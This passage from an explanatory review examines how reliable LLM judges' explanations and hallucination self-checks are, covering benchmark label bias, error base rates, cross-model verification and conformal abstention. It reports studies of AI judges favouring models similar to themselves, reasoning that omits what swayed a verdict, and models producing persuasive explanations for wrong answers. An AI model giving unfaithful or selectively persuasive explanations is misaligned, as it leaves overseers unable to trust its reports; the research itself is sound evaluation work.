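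Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, without fixed notes, hardly helped (76–82%). Part of the advantage of fixed notes may come from ties. Most experiments compared two paraphrases with the same content. When no labels were shown, judges with fixed notes called most of these pairs equal, while judges giving direct verdicts almost never did. Equal is the right answer for such pairs, but the advantage may be smaller for summaries that really differ.

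The paper also reports that explanations changed a lot when the labels changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. The average distance between explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, explanations that far apart would be nearly opposite in meaning. That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict, so the exact figures are hard to trust.

### Incomplete reasons can still matter

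In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a model's reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, so leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the stated steps played no part.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. When they then replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning evidently contributed to some of the answers.

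They also generated the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This suggests that a single explanation often omits an influence the model can report. But more attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata.

Other evidence also suggests that writing reasons affects verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. So reasons can be useful even if they are incomplete. But a user who wants to know whether a label swayed the verdict needs the explanation to mention the label, and one that leaves it out is no more useful for this purpose than an unfaithful one.

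### When a verdict depends on more than the rule

Judges often cite a rule or criterion for their verdicts. If a verdict results from applying the cited rule, it should stay the same when the prompt includes other rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Six judges decided whether 500 conversations with an AI broke these rules, checking either one rule at a time or all 57 together.

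In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the conversation against only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules, including that one.

How often a judge found violations changed by a statistically significant amount for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge. Almost all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest were for style rules, such as being concise, but all six judges were also more lenient about a safety rule against pursuing goals that nobody gave the model.

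A judge's stated reasons change along with its verdict. Liao and colleagues describe a conversation in which an AI tells a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a drunker driver. When GPT-OSS-120B was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, its stated reason was that the advice could encourage illegal behavior. When it was given all 57 rules, its stated reason was that the AI was encouraging safe behavior. Both reasons are plausible, so someone who saw only one could not tell that the judge could reach the opposite verdict on the same rule and text.

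Asking for a verdict on every rule doesn't solve this. When the judges had to list all 57 verdicts before giving an overall one, many of the listed verdicts differed from those the same judge gave when it checked each rule alone. The list still looked like a sound explanation, because the overall verdict nearly always followed from it. Requiring the list made three of the judges more consistent with their separate verdicts and two less so.

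Liao and colleagues count a case as inconsistent if the verdict on the whole set of rules doesn't match the one implied by the separate verdicts. They found this in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some increase is unavoidable because each added rule creates another chance for a mismatch. If every rule independently had a 5% chance of a mismatch, the rate would be about 10% with two rules and 95% with 57. The increase therefore doesn't prove that judges become more lenient with each added rule, though the comparisons of individual rules do show leniency in the full set.

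The study doesn't establish which verdicts are right. Checking each rule on its own could make a judge too strict, and lawyers also interpret a provision in light of those around it. But legal texts usually specify how provisions interact, while a judge model may weigh one rule against another without this appearing in its output. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that verdicts on one criterion change depending on the other criteria in the prompt.

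Two remedies made the judge Gemma 4 31B more consistent. Training it to match its own separate verdicts cut the inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules, including stating which ones take priority, changed 18–21% of the conversations from inconsistent to consistent and 4% from consistent to inconsistent. Explicit priorities also make verdicts easier to explain, since a reader can see which rule should take precedence.

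The numbers on a rating scale can affect verdicts too. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed judges' rating scales, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent", but kept the descriptions the same. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 to a text it would have given a 4 on the original scale. Because a judge's scores can also vary when nothing changes, the researchers repeated the original test for comparison.

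On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the test was unchanged, but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Agreement fell by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test set. A reason such as "this summary meets the description for a 4" may therefore be incomplete, because the number itself may also have influenced the score.

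An overall grade may also have little to do with the judge's grades on separate criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier study that tried to predict judges' overall verdicts from their scores on each criterion. The scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A reader shown DeepSeek's criterion scores could therefore mistake them for an explanation of its verdict.

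### What explanations are good for

Whether an explanation has to be faithful depends on its purpose. Leiter and colleagues argue that developers looking for faults in an evaluator need faithful explanations, as does anyone checking it for social bias. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could convince them that a faulty evaluator works. Faithfulness matters less when explanations are meant to make scores more informative for readers or to help annotators mark errors. An accurate evaluator whose explanations experts find plausible can then be enough.

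Suppose a judge's explanation is that the painter can't have exhibited in 1905 because the biography gives her year of birth as 1908. A reader can confirm this contradiction in the text, however the judge found it. If the explanation is only that the biography "seems unreliable", the reader has nothing specific to check.

Pointing to an error should also save time, because the reader can go straight to it. Leiter and colleagues expected explanations to make annotators much more efficient, but in 2023 they knew of no work that had tried this with explanations of translation scores.

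Checklists can also make the scores more consistent. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judge models graded exam answers much like expensive ones if they had a marking guide. Without the guide, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. But nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the guide, so the result is mostly further evidence for using a reference.

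Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told models to argue for the second-best answer to 500 commonsense questions. People rated how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

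Only GPT-4's explanations had a sizable effect. Before any explanation, the three groups' ratings already differed by more than that effect, although the answers were apparently the same. The models were also told to persuade, which judges usually aren't. Still, a judge that has to explain why it approved a wrong answer has a similar task.

People also rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so an explanation can evidently support a wrong answer without containing much that is obviously false. An automatic check for persuasive techniques found selective evidence in 79 of 100 explanations. Checking each statement is therefore not enough, because the problem may be what the explanation leaves out.

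A better check is whether the explanation correctly predicts what would change the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this with explanations of why a system had denied a request, using an exact check of whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. Three judges also rated 2,800 explanations each. When asked whether the reasons were true, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings barely separated the explanations that would lead to approval from the rest (AUROC 0.56–0.62).

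The judges were better at predicting whether acting on the explanation would work. The AUROC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Users can apply the same idea to test a judge's explanation without asking another model. If the explanation for a biography's reduced score is that it names York as the birthplace, users can change York to Hull, leave the rest unchanged, and have the judge score the text again several times. If the score doesn't improve, the birthplace probably wasn't the reason.

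## How are self-checking methods tested, and do the tests hold up?

A typical test of a self-check has four steps:

1. A model answers several hundred or several thousand questions with known answers.
2. A program or another model compares each answer with a reference and labels it right or wrong.
3. The detector gives each answer a suspicion score without using the reference.
4. The researchers compare the scores with the labels, usually by calculating the AUROC.

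Testing a detector therefore requires references, even though the detector itself doesn't use them. This limits what a test can show, because researchers can only label answers to questions that somebody has already settled, and they mostly choose short questions with one accepted answer. But people need a self-check most for text like the painter's biography, which nobody has checked.

The result also depends on the labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that tests calculate the AUROC from which answers are labeled right or wrong. If the labels contain errors, a detector can score well by predicting the labels instead of the truth.

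### Is it circular to test one model with another?

In the *Nature* study of semantic entropy, one model wrote the answers, another sorted them by meaning, and GPT-4 labeled them right or wrong. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, wrote in an accompanying *Nature* commentary that using a language model to evaluate a method built on language models "does seem circular, and might be biased", according to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*

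The main reply is that GPT-4 only had to compare each answer with a reference, which judges do much better than grading without one. Farquhar and colleagues also checked its labels against human ratings. They labeled all 150 claims in the biographies by hand, so the objection doesn't apply to those labels. If the model that sorts the answers makes mistakes unrelated to the labels, they will usually make the detector look worse.

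The sorting model and the labeling model could still make the same mistakes. Suppose the painter was born in Hull, and the samples alternate between "Hull" and "Kingston upon Hull", the city's official name. If both models wrongly treat these as different places, the detector gives a high entropy score, the labeling model marks "Kingston upon Hull" as wrong, and the test counts a false alarm as a success. This can happen even when average agreement with human ratings is good, because the few remaining errors could be the ones the two models share.

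Santilli and colleagues warn that this is most likely when the same model both labels the answers and forms part of the detector, though they expect such errors to be fairly rare. Lee and colleagues found that a judge may also override a reference that contradicts its own answer, in which case its label partly reflects that answer.

### How wrong labels can favor a detector

Many tests label answers by word overlap instead of asking a model. A common measure is ROUGE-L F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference (P) with the share of the reference's words that match the answer (R):

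F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If F1 is above a cutoff, the answer counts as right. With a cutoff of 0.3, the results can be odd:

| Answer | Reference | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | Hull | 1.00 | Right |
| She was born in Hull | Hull | 0.33 | Right |
| The painter was born in Hull | Hull | 0.29 | Wrong |
| Leeds, England | Hull, England | 0.50 | Right |

The third answer is correct, but it contains one word too many. Labels like these tend to mark long answers as wrong, which raises the test score of any detector that rates long answers as more likely to be wrong. Some detectors do this by design, such as those that use the probability of the whole answer.

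Suppose a test has 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group are right. A detector that flags every long answer does no better than chance, so its AUROC should be 0.50. If 20 of the 50 correct long answers are mislabeled as wrong, its measured AUROC rises to 0.60, compared with 0.52 if only 4 are mislabeled.

Labeling errors unrelated to length, or to anything else the detector uses, are less harmful. If the labels mark 20 of the 100 right answers as wrong at random, a perfect detector scores 0.92 instead of 1, and the length detector still scores 0.50 on average. Santilli and colleagues prove that unrelated errors add noise and can pull scores toward 0.5 without favoring any particular detector, but errors that correlate with a detector's scores bias its result.

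They then tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labeling answers, using four models and four question sets. The ranking of the detection methods depended on how the answers were labeled. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when the labels came from a language model. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and their ratings agreed best with the language models' labels.

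*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much this matters. It tested several detectors on answers to three sets of factual questions, first with ROUGE labels and then with labels from GPT-4o mini, which had the references. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE labels | Llama 3.1 8B, model's labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral 7B, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
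| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore (spread of the samples' internal states) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Eigenscore looked better than semantic entropy for both models with ROUGE labels, but worse with the other labels. The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on real Google searches, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure, but the fall is 31% relative to the starting value.

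Three people also labeled 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini marked as wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers. But GPT-4o mini's labels still need checking.

Length can also be a real sign of error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer even with GPT-4o mini's labels. When the models saw five example answers first, the average length of the samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which sorts answers by meaning, scored 0.773 and 0.732, only about 0.05 and 0.02 higher.

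Althoubi found an even stronger effect in mathematics, where he labeled answers by exact match, so long answers had no built-in disadvantage. On MATH-500, length alone had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93, presumably because a model writes more when a problem is hard for it. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.80.

Length can also explain the success of detectors that seem to measure something else, such as the doubts a model expresses. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's working had an AUROC of 0.81 on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.47, about chance, after Althoubi removed the effect of length. It is therefore a useful precaution to report the score for length alone beside that of any new detector.

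Even accurate labels can make a detector look worse than it is, because a right answer may be a lucky guess. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma 3 12B's correct answers on GPQA were guesses among the four options. A score based only on the model's output cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so he calculates that the best possible AUROC was about 0.74. Agreement scored 0.61, which is poor compared with a perfect score of 1 but less so compared with 0.74.

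### When the test material gives the answer away

Some tests use ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers instead of having the model write its own, and the way researchers present these pairs can reveal which answer is right. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that on four of six popular question sets, the prompt contained both a right and a wrong answer. On one of them, HaluEval, a program that only compared wording with the reference had an AUROC of 0.98.

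A program that has the reference should do well, but the prompt contained the same information, so a detector that reads a model's internal states could use it too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers itself.

They also ran the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT on 12 models. Its average AUROC was close to chance, at 0.54 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.56 on HaluBench, which covers several subjects.

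The TruthfulQA experiment wasn't a fair test of a self-check, though. The answers came with the question set, so the method compared a model's samples with text that the model hadn't written. Misconceptions are also errors that a model is likely to repeat. The paper also says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on another set, RAGTruth, but its table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

### How common the errors are

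A detector that works well in a test can raise mostly false alarms in use, simply because errors are rarer there. Its sensitivity is the share of false sentences that it flags (another name for recall), and its specificity is the share of true sentences that it lets through. If b is the share of sentences that are false, then

precision = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

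Take a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the GPT-3 biographies, 73% of sentences were false. Out of 1,000 such sentences, the detector would flag 584 of the 730 false ones and 27 of the 270 true ones, so 96% of its warnings would be correct. If only 5% of sentences were false, it would flag 40 of 50 false ones and 95 of 950 true ones, and only 30% of its warnings would be correct:

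| Sentences that are false | Flagged sentences that are false | Unflagged sentences that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 96% | 38% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |

The last column shows the opposite problem. When most sentences are false, nearly every warning is correct, but more than a third of the sentences that pass are also false.

The table assumes that the detector is equally good at every error rate, which may be too optimistic. Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors make up a larger share of larger models' errors, so a self-check may become less sensitive as the error rate falls.

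*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how much error rates can vary within a single test. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, answered 50 questions from each of three sets, for 600 answers in all. They got 93% wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on real Google searches and 2.5% on multiple-choice school science.

Cherif chose a cutoff for each detector on one dataset and applied it to the others. With cutoffs chosen on TruthfulQA, the detectors' average F1 (which combines precision and recall) was 0.85 on TruthfulQA itself, 0.82 on the Google searches and 0.06 on school science. Flagging every answer as wrong would have scored higher on the first two, with 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.85 on the searches.

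The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. Over all 600 answers, asking the model to rate its own claims had the highest AUROC (0.688), ahead of agreement between five samples (0.638). But when Cherif calculated an AUROC for each model and question set and averaged the results, agreement came first, with 0.686 against 0.627. Part of that lead comes from agreement's score of 0.93 on school science, where only five answers were wrong.

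Semantic entropy did worse than guessing when high entropy was taken as a sign of error. The small models often repeated a popular misconception when they were wrong and gave more varied answers when they were right, so high entropy went with correct answers. Cherif reversed this score and two others after seeing the results, which gave semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.527. Someone using the method on new questions wouldn't know in advance to reverse the score.

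### From biographies to mathematics

Results from one kind of text may not apply to another. In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?*, Verspoor says that the semantic entropy paper "only covers one little corner of this space". SelfCheckGPT's original test was also narrow, since it used only biographies.

Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, compared biographies with mathematics. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each of 998 problems from the AIME competition, and the researchers picked one at random to check against a human solution. They labeled 861 of these solutions (86%) as at least partly wrong. The results below come from an earlier version of the work, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025), in *SelfCheckAgent*. They are areas under the precision-recall curve, as in the original SelfCheckGPT experiment:

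| Way of comparing with the samples | Finding false sentences, biographies | Finding wrong solutions, mathematics | Finding true sentences, biographies | Finding right solutions, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 86.3 | 27.0 | 13.7 |
| NLI classifier | 92.5 | 87.6 | 66.1 | 17.5 |
| Prompting GPT-3.5 | 93.4 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 57.0 |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 94.0 | 93.9 | 74.1 | 24.3 |

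The NLI variant, one of the two best on biographies, was almost useless in mathematics. It scored 87.6 for finding wrong solutions, while guessing would have scored 86.3. Prompting GPT-3.5 worked much better. It closed 68% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score for wrong solutions, compared with 76% for false sentences in the biographies.

The NLI classifier probably failed because of the form of the text. Muhammed and colleagues note that two solutions can share nearly all their steps and end in different numbers, or take different routes to the same number. The solutions have a lot of similar text in the first case and very little in the second. Comparing only the final answers would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't catch a wrong step that happened to lead to the right number.

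Oddly, GPT-3.5 was much better than GPT-4o at identifying correct solutions. GPT-3.5 had also helped label the data by matching GPT-4o's answers to the official ones. People then verified the labels, so shared errors may have had little effect, but Santilli and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap.

### Languages with less training text

Models make more mistakes in languages that are rare in their training text, and self-checks might also fail in those languages. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used GPT-4o mini to translate simple factual questions, and about nine in ten of the translations they checked were correct.

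The published averages for questions about capitals work out as follows. The detector here is a classifier that Datta and colleagues trained on the models' internal states, separately for each language:

| Language | Right answers | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.79 |
| German | 64% | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 |

Accuracy fell far more than the AUROC did. Sampling methods showed a similar pattern on these questions, although they did worse overall. In Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, accuracy changed five to seven times as much as SelfCheckGPT's AUROC, which implies that the AUROC changed by roughly 7 to 9 points. Accuracy changed about four to five times as much as semantic entropy's AUROC, which implies a change of roughly 10 to 12 points.

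These ratios make the detectors look more robust than they are, because accuracy can fall to 0, while a detector is already useless at an AUROC of 0.5. A drop in AUROC from 0.65 to 0.55 is only ten points, but it removes two thirds of the detector's advantage over guessing.

Even a detector that worked equally well in both languages would leave users with more errors in Urdu. With the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity of the earlier example, about 6% of the answers it passed would be wrong at the English error rate of 23%, and 39% would be wrong at the Urdu error rate of 74%.

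The trained classifier also needs labeled answers in the language people will use it in. A similar classifier trained only on English answers had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English, but only about 0.52 in Urdu. Training on all five languages removed most of this drop.

### Compared with asking a stronger model

A self-check may beat guessing and still be worse than a simple alternative. At SemEval-2025, a competition in which research teams work on the same data, one task was to mark the exact words that were false in models' answers. The score was the number of words marked by both the system and people, divided by the number marked by either. If people mark two words and a system marks those two plus two others, it scores 50%.

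Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, entered a self-check that compares each word with several new answers from the same model. They also tried prompting GPT-4o mini to find the false words:

| Method | Average for ten languages |
|---|---|
| Marking everything as false | 37.5% |
| Self-check against the same model's answers | 40.9% |
| Comparison with GPT-4o mini's answers | 46.9% |
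| Prompting GPT-4o mini | 51.7% |

In four other languages, where the team had no labeled examples to set cutoffs for the self-check, it scored 28.1%, barely better than the 26.9% for marking everything. Prompting scored 49.9%.

In a closer look at Finnish, French, Swedish and Chinese, the self-check usually beat prompting when the model that wrote the answer had more than 8 billion parameters. Some of these comparisons used only a handful of answers, but the pattern is plausible because a small model's samples are poor evidence and GPT-4o mini has less of an advantage over a larger model. The self-check's low average therefore depends partly on how many answers came from small models.

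### Ranking answers and making decisions

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but a user has to act on the ranking, for example by choosing an answer or deciding which ones to look up. Althoubi tested whether good ranking leads to better choices by giving samples with better confidence scores more weight in a vote on the answer. The test covered 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models (counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and off separately) and five question sets.

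None of the study's 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement over plain majority voting after correction for multiple testing. Without the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Yet agreement between samples ranked answers well in the same study.

Weighting votes by confidence rarely changes the winner. Suppose five samples give York as the painter's birthplace, with 80% confidence each, and three give Hull, with 90% each. York gets 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 and Hull gets 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. Even with 100% confidence, Hull would reach only 3.0. In Althoubi's test, the weighted and plain votes produced the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

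Ranking questions by certainty is also a different task from choosing between answers to the same question. A score can correctly rate the painter's birthplace as less certain than the capital of France without indicating whether Hull or York is right. AUROC mostly measures how well a score ranks questions, while voting depends on how well it separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

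This result applies only to choosing an answer by weighted vote. Althoubi didn't test flagging doubtful answers for a person to check or declining to answer. Both uses require ranking questions from most to least suspect, so a good AUROC is more relevant to them, but it doesn't determine which score to use as the cutoff.

A cutoff that works for one model may be badly wrong for another. Althoubi combined six confidence signals into one score, fitted it on one family of models and applied it to others. The AUROC stayed above 0.8 in five of six cases. But when he fitted the score on Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 when he fitted it on Olmo 3 itself.

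## What would justify relying on a self-check score?

A model's own samples can't show how often the answers they agree on are wrong, so relying on a self-check score requires information from another source. Other models can provide some of it, as can people who label a few hundred outputs. Documents or program tests can settle some claims directly.

### Rewording the question and asking another model

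A model that repeats a wrong answer to a question may answer correctly when the question is reworded. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that repeatedly answers that 3,691 is not prime, usually with the false explanation that it is divisible by 7 and 13. Asked whether the only factors of 3,691 are itself and one, the same model correctly answers yes.

Their method adds both rewordings and a second model, the verifier:

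1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question, then drops any that no longer mean the same.
2. The original model answers each rewording.
3. The verifier answers the original question and each rewording.
4. A language model compares every new question and answer with the original question and answer. A pair with the same meaning counts as 0, and a pair with a different meaning counts as 1.
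5. A program averages these values within each group and combines the averages.

The fourth step compares pairs because "no" can mean "yes" after a rewording. "No" in reply to "Does 3,691 have any other factors?" means that it is prime. The combined score is

score = A + λ × (B + C)

where A is the average for the original model on the rewordings, B is the average for the verifier on the original question, and C is the average for the verifier on the rewordings. The weight λ reflects how far the user trusts the verifier, and is normally 1. If nine of ten rewordings contradict the original answer, the verifier contradicts it too, and so do eight of the verifier's ten other answers, the score is 0.9 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.7 out of a possible 3.

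Rewording the question improved detection on both sets of open questions. For GPT-3.5's answers to HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, the AUROC rose from 0.742 with ordinary repeated sampling to 0.813 with rewordings, and to 0.880 when a verifier, Guanaco-33B, answered the rewordings instead. On real Google searches, rewordings raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but using the verifier gave only 0.727. A second model that knows less about the subject can evidently be a worse check than putting the rewordings to the first model.

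The paper's best results, with AUROCs above 0.99, are weaker evidence. They come from yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, where the right answer was always yes, and about US senators, where it was always no. The researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. A model that said yes to every rewording would score perfectly on the prime number questions without checking any of the numbers. On the senator questions, the verifiers often refused to answer, and one of them caught only 21% of the false answers.

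Rewording the question still relies on what one model has learned. If the model has wrongly learned that the painter was born in York, it will probably give that answer however the question is phrased. Tan and colleagues found that a second model often doesn't make the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases.

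They used this to build a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. One classifier scores the verifier's internal states and another scores the first model's. The final score is a weighted average of the two. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier's classifier raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, and from 0.85 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5-14B on trivia.

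Much of the benefit seems to come from using a better model. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier for Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave the smaller model's states zero weight. With Llama 3.1 70B, the verifier alone scored 0.874 and the combination 0.879. This helps people with only black-box access to the first model, because the verifier needs only the text. They still need labelled answers to train the classifier, as well as access to the verifier's internal states.

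### Do different models make different mistakes?

The 9.6% figure probably understates how many mistakes two models share. An error counted as shared only if Llama also repeated it in every sample. Llama was also the larger model, so it presumably got many of the questions right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

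Switching to a model from another developer removes only a small part of this overlap. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would then agree on right answers that are marked wrong.

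Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. If both models are right on 80% of four-option questions, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, for a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of just their choices.

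Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models from other developers. Judges also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

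Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which leave few ways to be wrong, and neither includes the models of 2026. Open questions allow more wrong answers, so two models that both invent a birthplace may well choose different towns. Still, the trend matters for anyone hoping to fix a self-check by adding a second model. Suppose the first model is right 80% of the time and the second agrees with 85% of its right answers. An answer they agree on then has a 97% chance of being right if the second model repeats 10% of the first one's errors, 92% if it repeats 30%, and 85% if it repeats 60%. Only checking some of the answers can show which case applies.

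### Setting a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a cutoff that keeps the average error rate below a target. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses one to decide whether a model should answer at all. In one version, the model generates a greedy answer and ten sampled answers, and the score is the number of samples that match the greedy answer. If the score is below the cutoff, the system abstains.

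The rule is to choose the lowest cutoff for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (labelled questions + 1) ≤ target error rate

For example, suppose people have labelled 199 answers and the target is 5%:

| Matching samples required | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Value to compare with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 21 | 11.0% |
| 6 | 150 | 14 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 120 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 80 | 5 | 3.0% |

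The cutoff is 8. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. Among the 120 answers that users would see, 9 are wrong, which is 7.5%. A system that refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets half of the other 10 wrong would also meet the target.

The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, because a poor score leads to more refusals. But the guarantee doesn't make self-consistent errors detectable. If 12 of the wrong answers had matched all ten samples, even the strictest cutoff in the table would give 13/200, or 6.5%, and the system could meet the target only by refusing everything.

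The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled questions and the new one are like random draws from the same pool. A cutoff based on trivia questions therefore carries no guarantee for questions about regional painters. The assumption also fails if the developer replaces the model after people have labelled its answers. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can give a cutoff that is too lenient.

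The labels have to be right as well. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked automatic labels by hand on 100 answers from a set that included long ones. The usual word-overlap measure made 45 mistakes, while a language model that compared each answer with the reference made 4, after they adjusted its threshold.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, removed doubtful claims instead of refusing to answer. They used GPT-4 to split each text into claims and count how many of five other samples supported each claim. For each labelled text, they found the lowest cutoff such that only true claims remained at that cutoff and at every higher one. If the only false claim in the painter's biography is about her teacher, and only one sample supports it, the cutoff is two supporting samples.

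With 50 labelled texts and a target of 80%, the method sorts their 50 cutoffs and uses the 41st lowest for new texts. The probability that every claim left in a new text is true is then at least 80%. In the experiment, the method kept roughly half the claims in GPT-4 biographies and raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the steps raised the share of solutions without a false step by about 15 percentage points.

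The texts lose detail in the process. For example, one entry about several people named John Estes shrank to two sentences about a blues musician. An empty text would also count as correct. The result also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9 points when the researchers repeatedly used half the texts to set the cutoff and tested it on the rest.

A target of 80% can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 70% of the people in the pool are well known. If the texts about them are fully true 95% of the time and the texts about everyone else only 45% of the time, the overall figure is still 80%. Someone who mostly asks about obscure painters would need a cutoff based on labelled biographies of obscure painters.

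### Correcting an observed error rate

Labels can also correct an estimate of how often a model is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 25% of a model's outputs, and labelled examples show that it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The estimated true error rate is

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.70

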